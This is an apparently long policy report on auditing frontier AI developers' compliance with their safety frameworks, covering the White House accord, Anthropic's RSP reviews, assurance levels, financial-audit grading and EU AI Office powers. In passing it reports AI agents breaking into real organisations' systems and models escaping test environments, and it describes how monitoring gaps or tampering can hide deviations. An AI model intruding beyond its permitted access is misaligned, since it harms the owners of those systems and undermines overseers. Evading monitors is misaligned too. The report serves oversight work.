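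The accord doesn't specify what the reports should contain. A company could send its committee every log entry or a single page saying that it had complied, and either would count as a report. The four commitments also don't give the committee or the auditor a right to see the underlying records. Companies are to "partner with" the auditor, so the auditor's access depends on the contract the two sides sign.

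The accord is also about whether controls are "operating as intended", which overlaps only partly with whether a company followed its safety framework. An auditor who checked Anthropic's controls in early 2026 should have noticed that the contractors' classifiers were off, but might have had no reason to ask whether an evaluation was three days late or whether a manager had approved a release before the paperwork was complete.

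The agreement is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump compared it to a constitution, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. He called it "morally binding" and defended self-policing by saying the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. That is a reasonable point about judging whether a model is safe, but it is much less persuasive about compliance, since Toner didn't need to understand how GPT-4 worked to find out that two approvals were missing.

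The September text contained no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the administration's AI task force met the six companies in early December. The White House then published a list of five deadlines, which names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Stan (2026) gives the deadlines in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

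| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

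These commitments are voluntary too, and the last is only an aim. The companies have agreed when to hire an auditor, but Stan notes that they have set no date for the auditor to finish.

This order of events will probably make the first committee meetings less useful than they could be. An auditor who starts work on December 31 will have had a month at most, and the standards for judging the company may be only days old. In January, the directors will therefore have to get most of their information from managers and the new internal team. The directors could still use the meeting to decide what they will receive from then on, and in what form, before a deviation occurs that someone would prefer they not see.

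## What external auditors need to see

The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but they haven't said what those auditors will read. An auditor could judge whether a developer's argument about the risk from its models is sound, check whether the developer followed its own procedures, or check whether its noncompliance records are complete. The records an auditor sees should depend on which of these jobs they are doing, and each job can miss different problems.

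| Job | Records the outsider needs most | What the outsider could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk argument | The unredacted argument, the test results and the data behind them | A skipped approval that the argument doesn't mention |
| Checking procedures | Every version of the framework, dated approvals, the noncompliance log, staff interviews | A badly designed test that the company ran on time |
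| Checking completeness | Deployment dates, evaluation runs, access logs and other evidence that the compliance team doesn't write | A deviation that left no trace in any system |

Anthropic has detailed rules for outside reviews of its risk arguments and has promised outside reviews of its procedures, but its RSP doesn't require anyone to check that its noncompliance records are complete.

### External review of Risk Reports

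Under the RSP, an external reviewer gets a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic can redact the reviewer's copy only where it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because something is sensitive. The reviewer assesses the evidence and reasoning, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Apart from confidential information, the reviewer can publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

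These are good terms, but Anthropic rarely has to offer them. It must get a full review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the overall level of risk. The Trust can request a review at any time, and it also approves the choice of reviewer. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thezvi thought it should at least request one for the next report.

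METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

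METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that its own earlier research showed how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR presumably needed the individual answers to find this error, since a summary would not have revealed it.

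METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. Its own tests suggested the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. A reviewer with only Anthropic's material would probably have had to disagree with the conclusion or leave the question open.

Even an unredacted Risk Report contains only what the company thought to include. When Anthropic published the February report, its biological classifiers were off on the platforms that contractors used. The company later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so a reviewer could have read the whole report without learning that those platforms were relevant to risk.

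A statement about redactions covers only the material an auditor was shown. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore trust that the public version is a fair guide to what METR relied on, but they can't tell from this whether the companies showed METR everything important.

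### The procedural compliance review

The RSP has only two sentences on the annual procedural compliance review, which covers the policy's "main procedural commitments". They don't specify who can do the review, what the reviewer may read or whether anyone will publish the result. The Trust's power to approve reviewers applies only to reviews of Risk Reports.

Anthropic had made this commitment by May 2025, so at least one review should have been due by now. There is no mention of one in Anthropic's log of policy updates up to May 26, 2026, and the company doesn't appear to have published a result, a reviewer's name or a list of what a reviewer saw. It may have commissioned a review and kept it private, which the policy allows. The list of four shortfalls from 2024 came from the company's review of itself.

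The records a reviewer needs depend largely on which commitments count as "main". A reviewer could confirm from public documents that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on schedule. But to check that the company promptly investigated every report of noncompliance, the reviewer would need the investigation files, including those for reports the company didn't substantiate.

The most detailed guide to such reviews comes from Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They sort the evidence into four tiers:

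- Structural sources describe how the company means to govern itself, and include organisation charts, board minutes and public statements.
- Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational sources show what staff do from day to day. A reviewer might interview them, read their message threads or watch a process from start to finish.
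- Technical sources include test results, monitoring tools and system logs.

Most noncompliance records are procedural or operational. An investigation file is an internal report, for example, and an argument between two engineers about whether to delay a test is probably in a message thread. The most basic review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only structural sources. The reviewer would see no noncompliance records unless a deviation had reached the board minutes, but the company could still announce that it had been reviewed. A more ambitious version adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and the most comprehensive one uses all four tiers.

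The reviewer also has to turn vague promises into something testable. Homewood and colleagues suggest listing controls (specific policies, processes or technical measures) for each promise. Their example is a promise to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. Its controls include having two named people monitor the safety case and having staff meet to check it after every release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records any that the company hasn't put in place.

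Yes-or-no questions like these are much easier to answer than whether a company "maintained" a safety case. But the company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review, so it can choose easy ones. The company could also hold every meeting and still have a wrong safety case.

Homewood and colleagues expect the board to get a detailed report of the findings and suggest that Anthropic's Trust could get a similar one. For a comprehensive review, they propose that the company publish a summary, give fuller results in confidence to government bodies and other key stakeholders, and delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. The RSP does not commit Anthropic to any of these measures.

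### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing whole companies, including their models, their security and their safety decisions. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can miss |
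|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Access to several versions of a model, written statements from the company, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, decision records, information on past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
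| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, authority to examine any system or decision, continuous access to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

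Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon, and AAL-4 later that year.

For noncompliance records, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word, so they probably wouldn't notice a missing entry. At AAL-2, the auditor reads release checklists and escalation logs, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. One sample conclusion at this level is that the company followed "the release gate" for a particular deployment, which is useful but covers only that deployment.

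An AAL-3 auditor would see safety exceptions at the time managers granted them. In the hypothetical quarter described earlier, on March 10 a manager let a minor update skip a test, and that exception was still open at the end of the month. An annual reviewer might not read about it until the following winter, when it would be too late to object.

A company could refuse to hand over a record. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the company, as they say financial auditing standards already require, and they want a fair way to settle disputes. That rule would be worth having even at AAL-1, because without it a company might do better by withholding a damaging file than by sharing it.

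### Illustration: an audit of one quarter

Suppose an auditor arrives in April to check the imaginary developer whose log had eight entries for January to March. The auditor first gets every version of the framework in force during the quarter and any written decisions about what it means. The auditor then uses these documents to list what the company had to do and by when.

Next, the auditor checks whether the company corrected the problems in the log. The February 10 entry, closed on February 20, concerns an evaluation that left out a standard elicitation technique. The auditor asks for the record of a second run that included the technique, with its date and score. If the file contains only a note that the risk was low, the company closed the entry without correcting anything. For the former employee who still had access to a model, the auditor checks the access log to see whether anyone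 used the account before the company shut it.

The auditor can check all eight entries, but a bigger developer might have 200. If one in ten had a bad correction, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. If only one entry had a bad correction, a sample of that size would catch it one time in eight. Because a random sample can easily miss a single serious problem, the auditor should also read every entry that anyone downgraded, merged with another or rated as severe.

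None of this can reveal a deviation that nobody logged. To find one, the auditor has to start from other evidence and check whether the log has a matching entry. Financial auditors also work in both directions, tracing the accounts to receipts to find recorded payments that never happened, and receipts to the accounts to find payments that someone left out.

The auditor asks the engineers who run the servers, not the compliance team, for a list of every deployment in the quarter, including internal tools and early access for partners. The auditor then adds dates from the evaluation system and approval records.

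| Deployment | Began | Required evaluation finished | Safety review finished | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | January 20 | January 15 | January 24 | Yes |
| Internal coding tool | February 9 | February 5 | February 8 | None needed |
| Early access for partners | February 23 | March 3 | February 20 | None |
| Minor update | March 10 | Skipped under an exception | March 9 | Yes |

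The partners got the model eight days before its evaluation finished, and the log has no entry for it. The compliance team may reply that early access doesn't count as deployment under the framework. It may be right, but the auditor should ask when someone decided that and where they wrote it down. If the decision dates from April, after the auditor's question, rather than from January, it looks more like an excuse than an interpretation of the rules.

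Once the auditor has an independent list of deviations, they can use the matching method described earlier to make a rough estimate of how many deviations both they and the staff missed.

Simple counts can also reveal gaps in monitoring. When Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on the contractor platforms, the software flag that disabled them had also disabled their logging. An auditor who asked to see the flagged conversations would have received none and might have concluded that the contractors were well behaved. Comparing the number of conversations on those platforms with the number a classifier had checked would have revealed the problem, because the second number would have been zero.

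Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody has looked at it. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since planned an independent review with METR, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

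Because Anthropic's own search missed a set of transcripts, an outside reviewer should start by checking that the collection is complete. Records of computing use would help, because a large evaluation shows up in them and the reviewer could ask about any that has no transcripts. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of accounting for the higher levels of assurance, but warn that it is technically hard and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to trust the company's figures.

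The auditor should also talk to staff in private. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about compliance problems they had not shared with senior management. An engineer who remembers a rushed launch can tell the auditor which week's records to examine.

### How financial auditors grade failures

After finding problems, the auditor has to decide who should hear about each one. American financial auditing already has a system for this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and most large ones must have an auditor assess those controls too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises these auditors, defines three grades of failure in its Auditing Standard 2201.

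| Grade | Meaning | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control doesn't let staff prevent or detect errors in the accounts in good time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the board's audit committee |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will get through | Management, the audit committee and the public |

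A deficiency's grade depends on the error or fraud it could allow, whether or not any has occurred. If one employee can empty a company's bank account without a second signature, the control is weak even if that employee is honest. Several small deficiencies can also add up to a material weakness.

On this scale, Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 would get the lowest grade. The missing elicitation techniques might be a significant deficiency, because without them a dangerous ability could have gone unnoticed. The missing classifiers look like a material weakness, because Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026. The PCAOB treats a correction to past accounts as a sign of material weakness, and Anthropic's upward revision of its February risk rating is a fairly close equivalent.

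The rule about who must be told what would transfer well. At present, Anthropic's managers can decide case by case whether a risk is "material" enough for prompt notice to the board. Graded rules would still require judgement, but managers would have to record a grade that an auditor could challenge. Once its shares trade publicly, Anthropic will have to report material weaknesses in its accounting controls, so its directors will be familiar with the system.

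The definition of "material" is harder to borrow from accounting. An accountant can compare an error with the company's profits, but there is no agreed measure of how much a skipped test raises the risk of a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues similarly acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change to a model should require a new certification. Until there is an agreed measure of risk, a developer could grade each failure by which control failed. For example, any failure of a protection against biological weapons could be reported to the board, however brief it was.

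An AI auditor should also assess safety controls over the whole reporting period. Companies assess their financial controls as of the last day of the financial year, so a company that fixes a weakness before then can usually still report that its controls are effective. That makes some sense for annual accounts, which the company can correct before publishing them. It would be a bad rule for AI safety, because a developer could run without classifiers for eleven months, switch them on in April and report effective controls in December.

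The public also learns very little about lesser failures under the financial system. Auditors don't have to search for every deficiency, and companies don't have to publish the ones below a material weakness. If Anthropic had followed these rules in 2024, it probably wouldn't have had to publish any of its four shortfalls. The grades should therefore set a minimum for disclosure without giving companies a reason to publish less than they do now.

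### Conflicts of interest, scarce expertise and leaks

A company that pays its auditor can replace it. Homewood and colleagues expect this to produce some overly positive reviews, especially from small firms that get much of their revenue from one client, though auditors also have a reputation to protect. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment by someone other than the audited company. They also want a body like the PCAOB to check the auditors.

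Anthropic's rules bar Risk Report reviewers whose success depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which could still allow a firm that gets 80% of its revenue from them. The RSP sets no such rule for procedural reviewers. A conflict of interest is probably less damaging there, since it's easier to slant an opinion about risk than to misstate the date a test finished.

Few firms are qualified to do all this work. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and handle secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, have the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two kinds of firm. An accounting firm could do most of the work in the invented audit, because comparing dates takes more patience than technical knowledge. It could ask a specialist whether a correction to a test was any good.

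The RSP acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations for external reviews of Risk Reports. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them. The accord may have a similar effect, although six companies looking for auditors in the same month will compete for very few experienced people. Some of the proposals' supporters also have an interest in this, since people from METR contributed to both papers and people from Apollo Research contributed to the later one.

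Auditors can also leak what they read or lose it to hackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest secure reading rooms, background checks, a record of every file the auditor opens, and dividing the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Checking noncompliance records is less risky than a full technical audit. The auditor in the example needed to know that an evaluation finished on March 3, but didn't need the biology questions in it or a copy of the model.

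A procedural review doesn't establish that a company's models are safe. A developer could pass with a framework that demands very little, or by running a poor test on time. Homewood and colleagues accept this and leave the adequacy of the framework to a separate review. That is reasonable if the company doesn't advertise a clean procedural review as proof of safety, and if the people judging its risk argument can read the procedural findings. In early 2026, for example, a procedural reviewer who counted classifier checks could have warned anyone assessing the February Risk Report that a protection against biological weapons was off for tens of thousands of people.

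## What the EU AI Office receives and can demand

A developer chooses its auditor and can largely decide what the auditor sees. It has much less control over the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents and fine a company that withholds them. Most leading developers have also signed a code that requires them to write an account of any departures from their safety framework and explain the reasons. But they only have to send that account to the Office if it asks, so the Office doesn't routinely learn about departures.

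### A voluntary code

The AI Act applies its strictest safety rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides it.

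Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, EU regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's, and warns that it may get more requests for information than signatories do. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into line with the Act, according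 to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Signatories promise to carry out their frameworks, so a deviation normally breaches the Code. Unlike a deviation by a large developer in California, it isn't automatically illegal, because the company can argue that it met the Act's requirements in another way. What appears in the company's European paperwork also depends on which document it treats as its framework for the Code. If OpenAI broke a promise made only in its older Preparedness Framework, for example, the deviation might never appear there.

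### What the Office receives without asking

| Document | When the Office gets it | What it could reveal about deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval | The rules the company has set itself |
| Framework update | Within five business days of final approval | Which rules changed, and the company's reasons |
| Model Report | By the day the model goes on the EU market | How the company tested and protected the model |
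| Model Report update | Within five business days of final approval | A failed protection, if the failure undermines the case that the risk is acceptable |
| Serious incident report | Two to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved | A deviation that contributed to the harm |

A company must approve its first framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The Office gets the framework unredacted. Each update comes with a changelog that describes what changed and why.

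This gives the Office a better history of the rules than most outside readers have. An official with both versions and the changelog could at least ask whether the company changed a rule because it was a bad rule or because the company had broken it. But the company doesn't have to give that reason in the changelog. "We clarified how to measure the testing interval" would be an accurate entry even if the company had just missed the deadline.

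The Model Report is much longer. It must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, describe the protections and their limitations, and give the results of the relevant tests. For each test, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The report must also describe how testers drew out the model's abilities, so an expert at the Office could have noticed the elicitation techniques missing in 2024, though probably not a test that finished three days late.

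If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and follow it with the full one up to 15 business days later. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or the company is about to release a better one.

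A serious deviation can reach the Office through an updated Model Report. If a developer's report describes its biological classifiers and the developer later finds a gap like Anthropic's, it would have a hard time explaining why the report didn't need an update. However, the Code requires the update only "within a reasonable amount of time", and the five business days start when the company approves it.

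The deadlines for serious incidents are firmer. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI took about a month to report the Medicare portal break-in. Under the Code, it would have had five days if the portal had belonged to an EU country and the break-in had counted as serious.

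The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers any failures of the company's protections. The Office should therefore learn about a deviation that helped cause serious harm, but the company does not have to report one that harmed nobody.

### The framework assessment

The document most relevant to deviations is the framework assessment. A signatory must carry one out at least every 12 months, counting from when it puts its model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss that suggests the risk is unacceptable, and a protection that has become materially less effective. The missing classifiers would be a strong case for an early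 assessment, but a single late test probably would not.

The assessment has two parts. In the first, the company considers whether its framework suits the risks of its models, including how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. In the second, it examines whether it has followed the framework. It must cover "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the previous assessment, and any measures it needs to take to keep following the framework. If these reveal a risk of further deviations, it must also write a plan to prevent them.

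The word "any" sets no minimum size, so the three-day delay of 2024 and all six deviations in the invented quarter described earlier would belong in the assessment.

The Code's notification rules in Measure 1.4 require signatories to give the Office their framework and its updates, but not the assessment. The assessment isn't part of the Model Report either, which covers a model's risks and protections rather than the company's record of keeping its promises. The Office therefore gets the assessment only on request. If the company later changes its framework, the Office will receive the new version and the changelog, but may not be able to tell which deviations led to the change.

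A developer could volunteer more by promising to send the Office each assessment. A sample framework from METR (2025) has separate headings for record keeping and for the triggers and contents of assessments, where a company could add this promise. The Office could also ask every signatory for its latest assessment each year.

Even then, the Office would receive a case summary that the company wrote about itself. The Code doesn't require the company to include the date of the first warning, the number of people who reported the problem, or later changes to its severity, so the assessment could omit the same facts that the board's summary left out in the invented quarter.

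### Who is responsible inside the company

The Code divides responsibility for managing severe risks into four jobs and describes an arrangement that the Office will presume is good enough for a large company.

| Job | Who does it under that arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, who delegate to operational managers |
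| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Giving the overseers assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with support from internal audit staff and outside auditors where appropriate |

Separating the second and third jobs would help with noncompliance records, because the executive who wants to release a model would not also check how the company handles its risks. Anthropic's RSO does some of both jobs under the RSP, but the company may have assigned the monitoring job to someone else under the Code. Signatories can also choose a different structure.

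The board or independent body should receive assurance that the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. The Code does not explicitly require a large company's board to receive the framework assessment. It does give approval of the assessment as an example of what the board of a small or medium-sized company might do, so a small company's directors have a clearer route to a list of deviations than the directors of a large company such as OpenAI.

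Directors of a large company could rely on Measure 8.2 instead. It requires the company to give the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate resources, including "access to information and knowledge". A board committee assigned to oversee risk could reasonably argue that this includes the assessment and the records behind it.

### Powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether the company complies. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline for the answer.

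Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when the documents are not enough to determine whether a company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code. An evaluation could show that a protection doesn't work, but not whether a manager skipped an earlier test.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, and it can restrict a model or take it off the market. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

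The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with annual revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a violation. The Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, as well as for breaking the Act's main rules.

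This last power makes it more useful to request the framework assessment. A compliance manager who leaves an embarrassing deviation out of an assessment that stays in the company has breached a voluntary code. If the company sends the same assessment to the Commission in response to a formal request, the omission could lead to a fine.

The Office also has sources of information that companies don't control. It has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on these models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the invented quarter, the employee who reported the missing classifier could have gone to the Office after the triage team closed the report.

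### Whether a request could reach the raw log

Article 91 is broad enough to cover a raw log of deviations. Signatories use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, so a record of when they departed from their frameworks is relevant. Article 78 limits requests to what is "strictly necessary", so a company could still object that the Commission does not need the entire log. The Office could answer this objection by first requesting the kind of numbered list described earlier.

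The AI Office would need to ask for the original entries. The Code requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show the Office how they followed the Code. But they don't have to keep this information in one place, and may compile it when the Office asks. A company that does this is writing a new summary, knowing that the Office will read it.

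Some of the original records may also be gone. Signatories must keep technical documentation for at least ten years after releasing a model, and incident records for at least five. The ten-year rule doesn't clearly cover records of key decisions, and no rule in the Code specifically requires a log of deviations. Samwald and colleagues note that information relevant to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company realises the incident has happened. OpenAI lost evidence in this way before the Hugging Face breach became public.

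These articles don't give the Office the power to search a developer's premises, though the Commission's competition officials can do so in their own cases. The Office can't easily tell whether a log is complete, so it would need the same independent evidence that an auditor would.

### Confidentiality and legal privilege

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, to keep the data secure, and to delete it once it is no longer needed. The same protection applies to what signatories send under the Code, so a company can't refuse a request just because a record is commercially sensitive. Confidentiality also means the public may never learn about a deviation the Office has found. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if necessary to deal with systemic risks, and they don't have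 to publish framework assessments.

Legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers from courts and authorities, is a stronger ground for refusal. The AI Act has no article on it and leaves the detailed safeguards for fining procedures to separate Commission rules. Competition law is probably the best guide to its scope, since companies have contested the Commission's demands for their files in that field for decades.

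In *AM & S* (1982), the EU's Court of Justice protected communications with a lawyer if they serve the company's defence and the lawyer is independent and qualified to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), it confirmed that the company's own staff lawyers don't count as independent. If the same approach applies under the AI Act, a memo about a deviation might be privileged in California but not in the EU if it was written by an American developer's in-house lawyer, or by a San Francisco law firm with no EU-qualified lawyers involved.

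A raw log would rarely be privileged in either place, because engineers write the entries in the course of their work, and sending a copy to a lawyer afterwards doesn't make them legal advice. An investigation file is more likely to contain some privileged pages, such as a European law firm's opinion on whether the company broke the Act. The company could withhold those pages and hand over the rest.

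Competition law also gives the Office a reason to prefer existing records. In *Orkem* (1989), the court held that the Commission can make a company hand over documents that help prove a violation, but can't force it to give answers that admit one. A company might use this rule to resist a question such as "When did you break your framework?", but would have more trouble using it to withhold an existing log.

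### How the Commission has used its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Some Chinese companies also received requests, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

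By October the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that broke into other organisations' systems. It had reviewed the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

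The Commission later followed up with both companies, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December, it was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

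In the questions it has described, the Commission does not ask for a framework assessment or a log of deviations. The question about changed practices comes closest, since a company answering honestly might mention which earlier practices had failed. But the Commission bases that question on incidents that were already public, so it may not ask a company with no known incident.

The Act may also not cover everything that happens during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. A narrow reading would weaken the Office's access to noncompliance records, because many deviations happen before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the Code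 would find that reading hard to defend, since the Code recognises that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development.

### Judging companies by their own criteria

The Office often has to judge a company against rules that the company wrote. Signatories define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, and that companies can present debatable judgements as purely technical ones. For example, when OpenAI tested its Astra model for dangerous abilities, it counted each refusal to help as if the model had succeeded. This choice is cautious and defensible, but if another company chose differently, the Office would have trouble comparing their results.

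The arrangement has some advantages. Developers know their models best, and a detailed EU rulebook could be out of date within months. CSET points out that companies must set their criteria in advance, so they can't quietly accept more risk when a release is due. They can still amend the framework, but the Office will see the amendment.

The main problem with reading noncompliance records is that a weak framework produces few deviations. A company that promises to test its models every six months will miss fewer deadlines than one that promises to test every three months, and its assessment will look better even if it tests less. The Office should therefore read each assessment alongside the company's framework and not rank companies by their number of deviations.

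Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make these judgements. Each developer would remain free to choose, but would disclose what it chose at each point and why. This would make weak promises easier to spot, but would not show whether developers kept them. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing use and test results.

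### Hungary's plan for EU teams inside developers

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal paper proposing that EU experts in a Frontier AI Safety Team join companies' work while a model is still being developed and tested. The experts could carry out their own risk assessments and could slow or stop development of a model they judged dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argued in December that developers' voluntary commitments are not enough.

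The strongest argument for the plan is that the EU would learn about problems sooner. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post. An official working inside the company might have heard about the earlier warnings in May or June. In the invented quarter, such an official could have asked on January 15 why the triage team had closed the classifier report, instead of reading about the repair in an assessment up to a year later.

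However, it would be hard to staff. Virkkunen has said that testing these models properly takes highly skilled people, experience and time, and the developers are hiring the same people. Most leading developers are also American. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but placing officials in a San Francisco office and giving them the power to stop a project would need the company's cooperation and probably the US government's tolerance.

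Officials who work beside the same engineers for months may also start to share the engineers' view of which lapses matter, though rotating officials between companies would help. If the team could stop a model and didn't, the company could cite that decision in its defense after an accident. Some employees might also write less down if an official could read it, which is a risk with any outside access.

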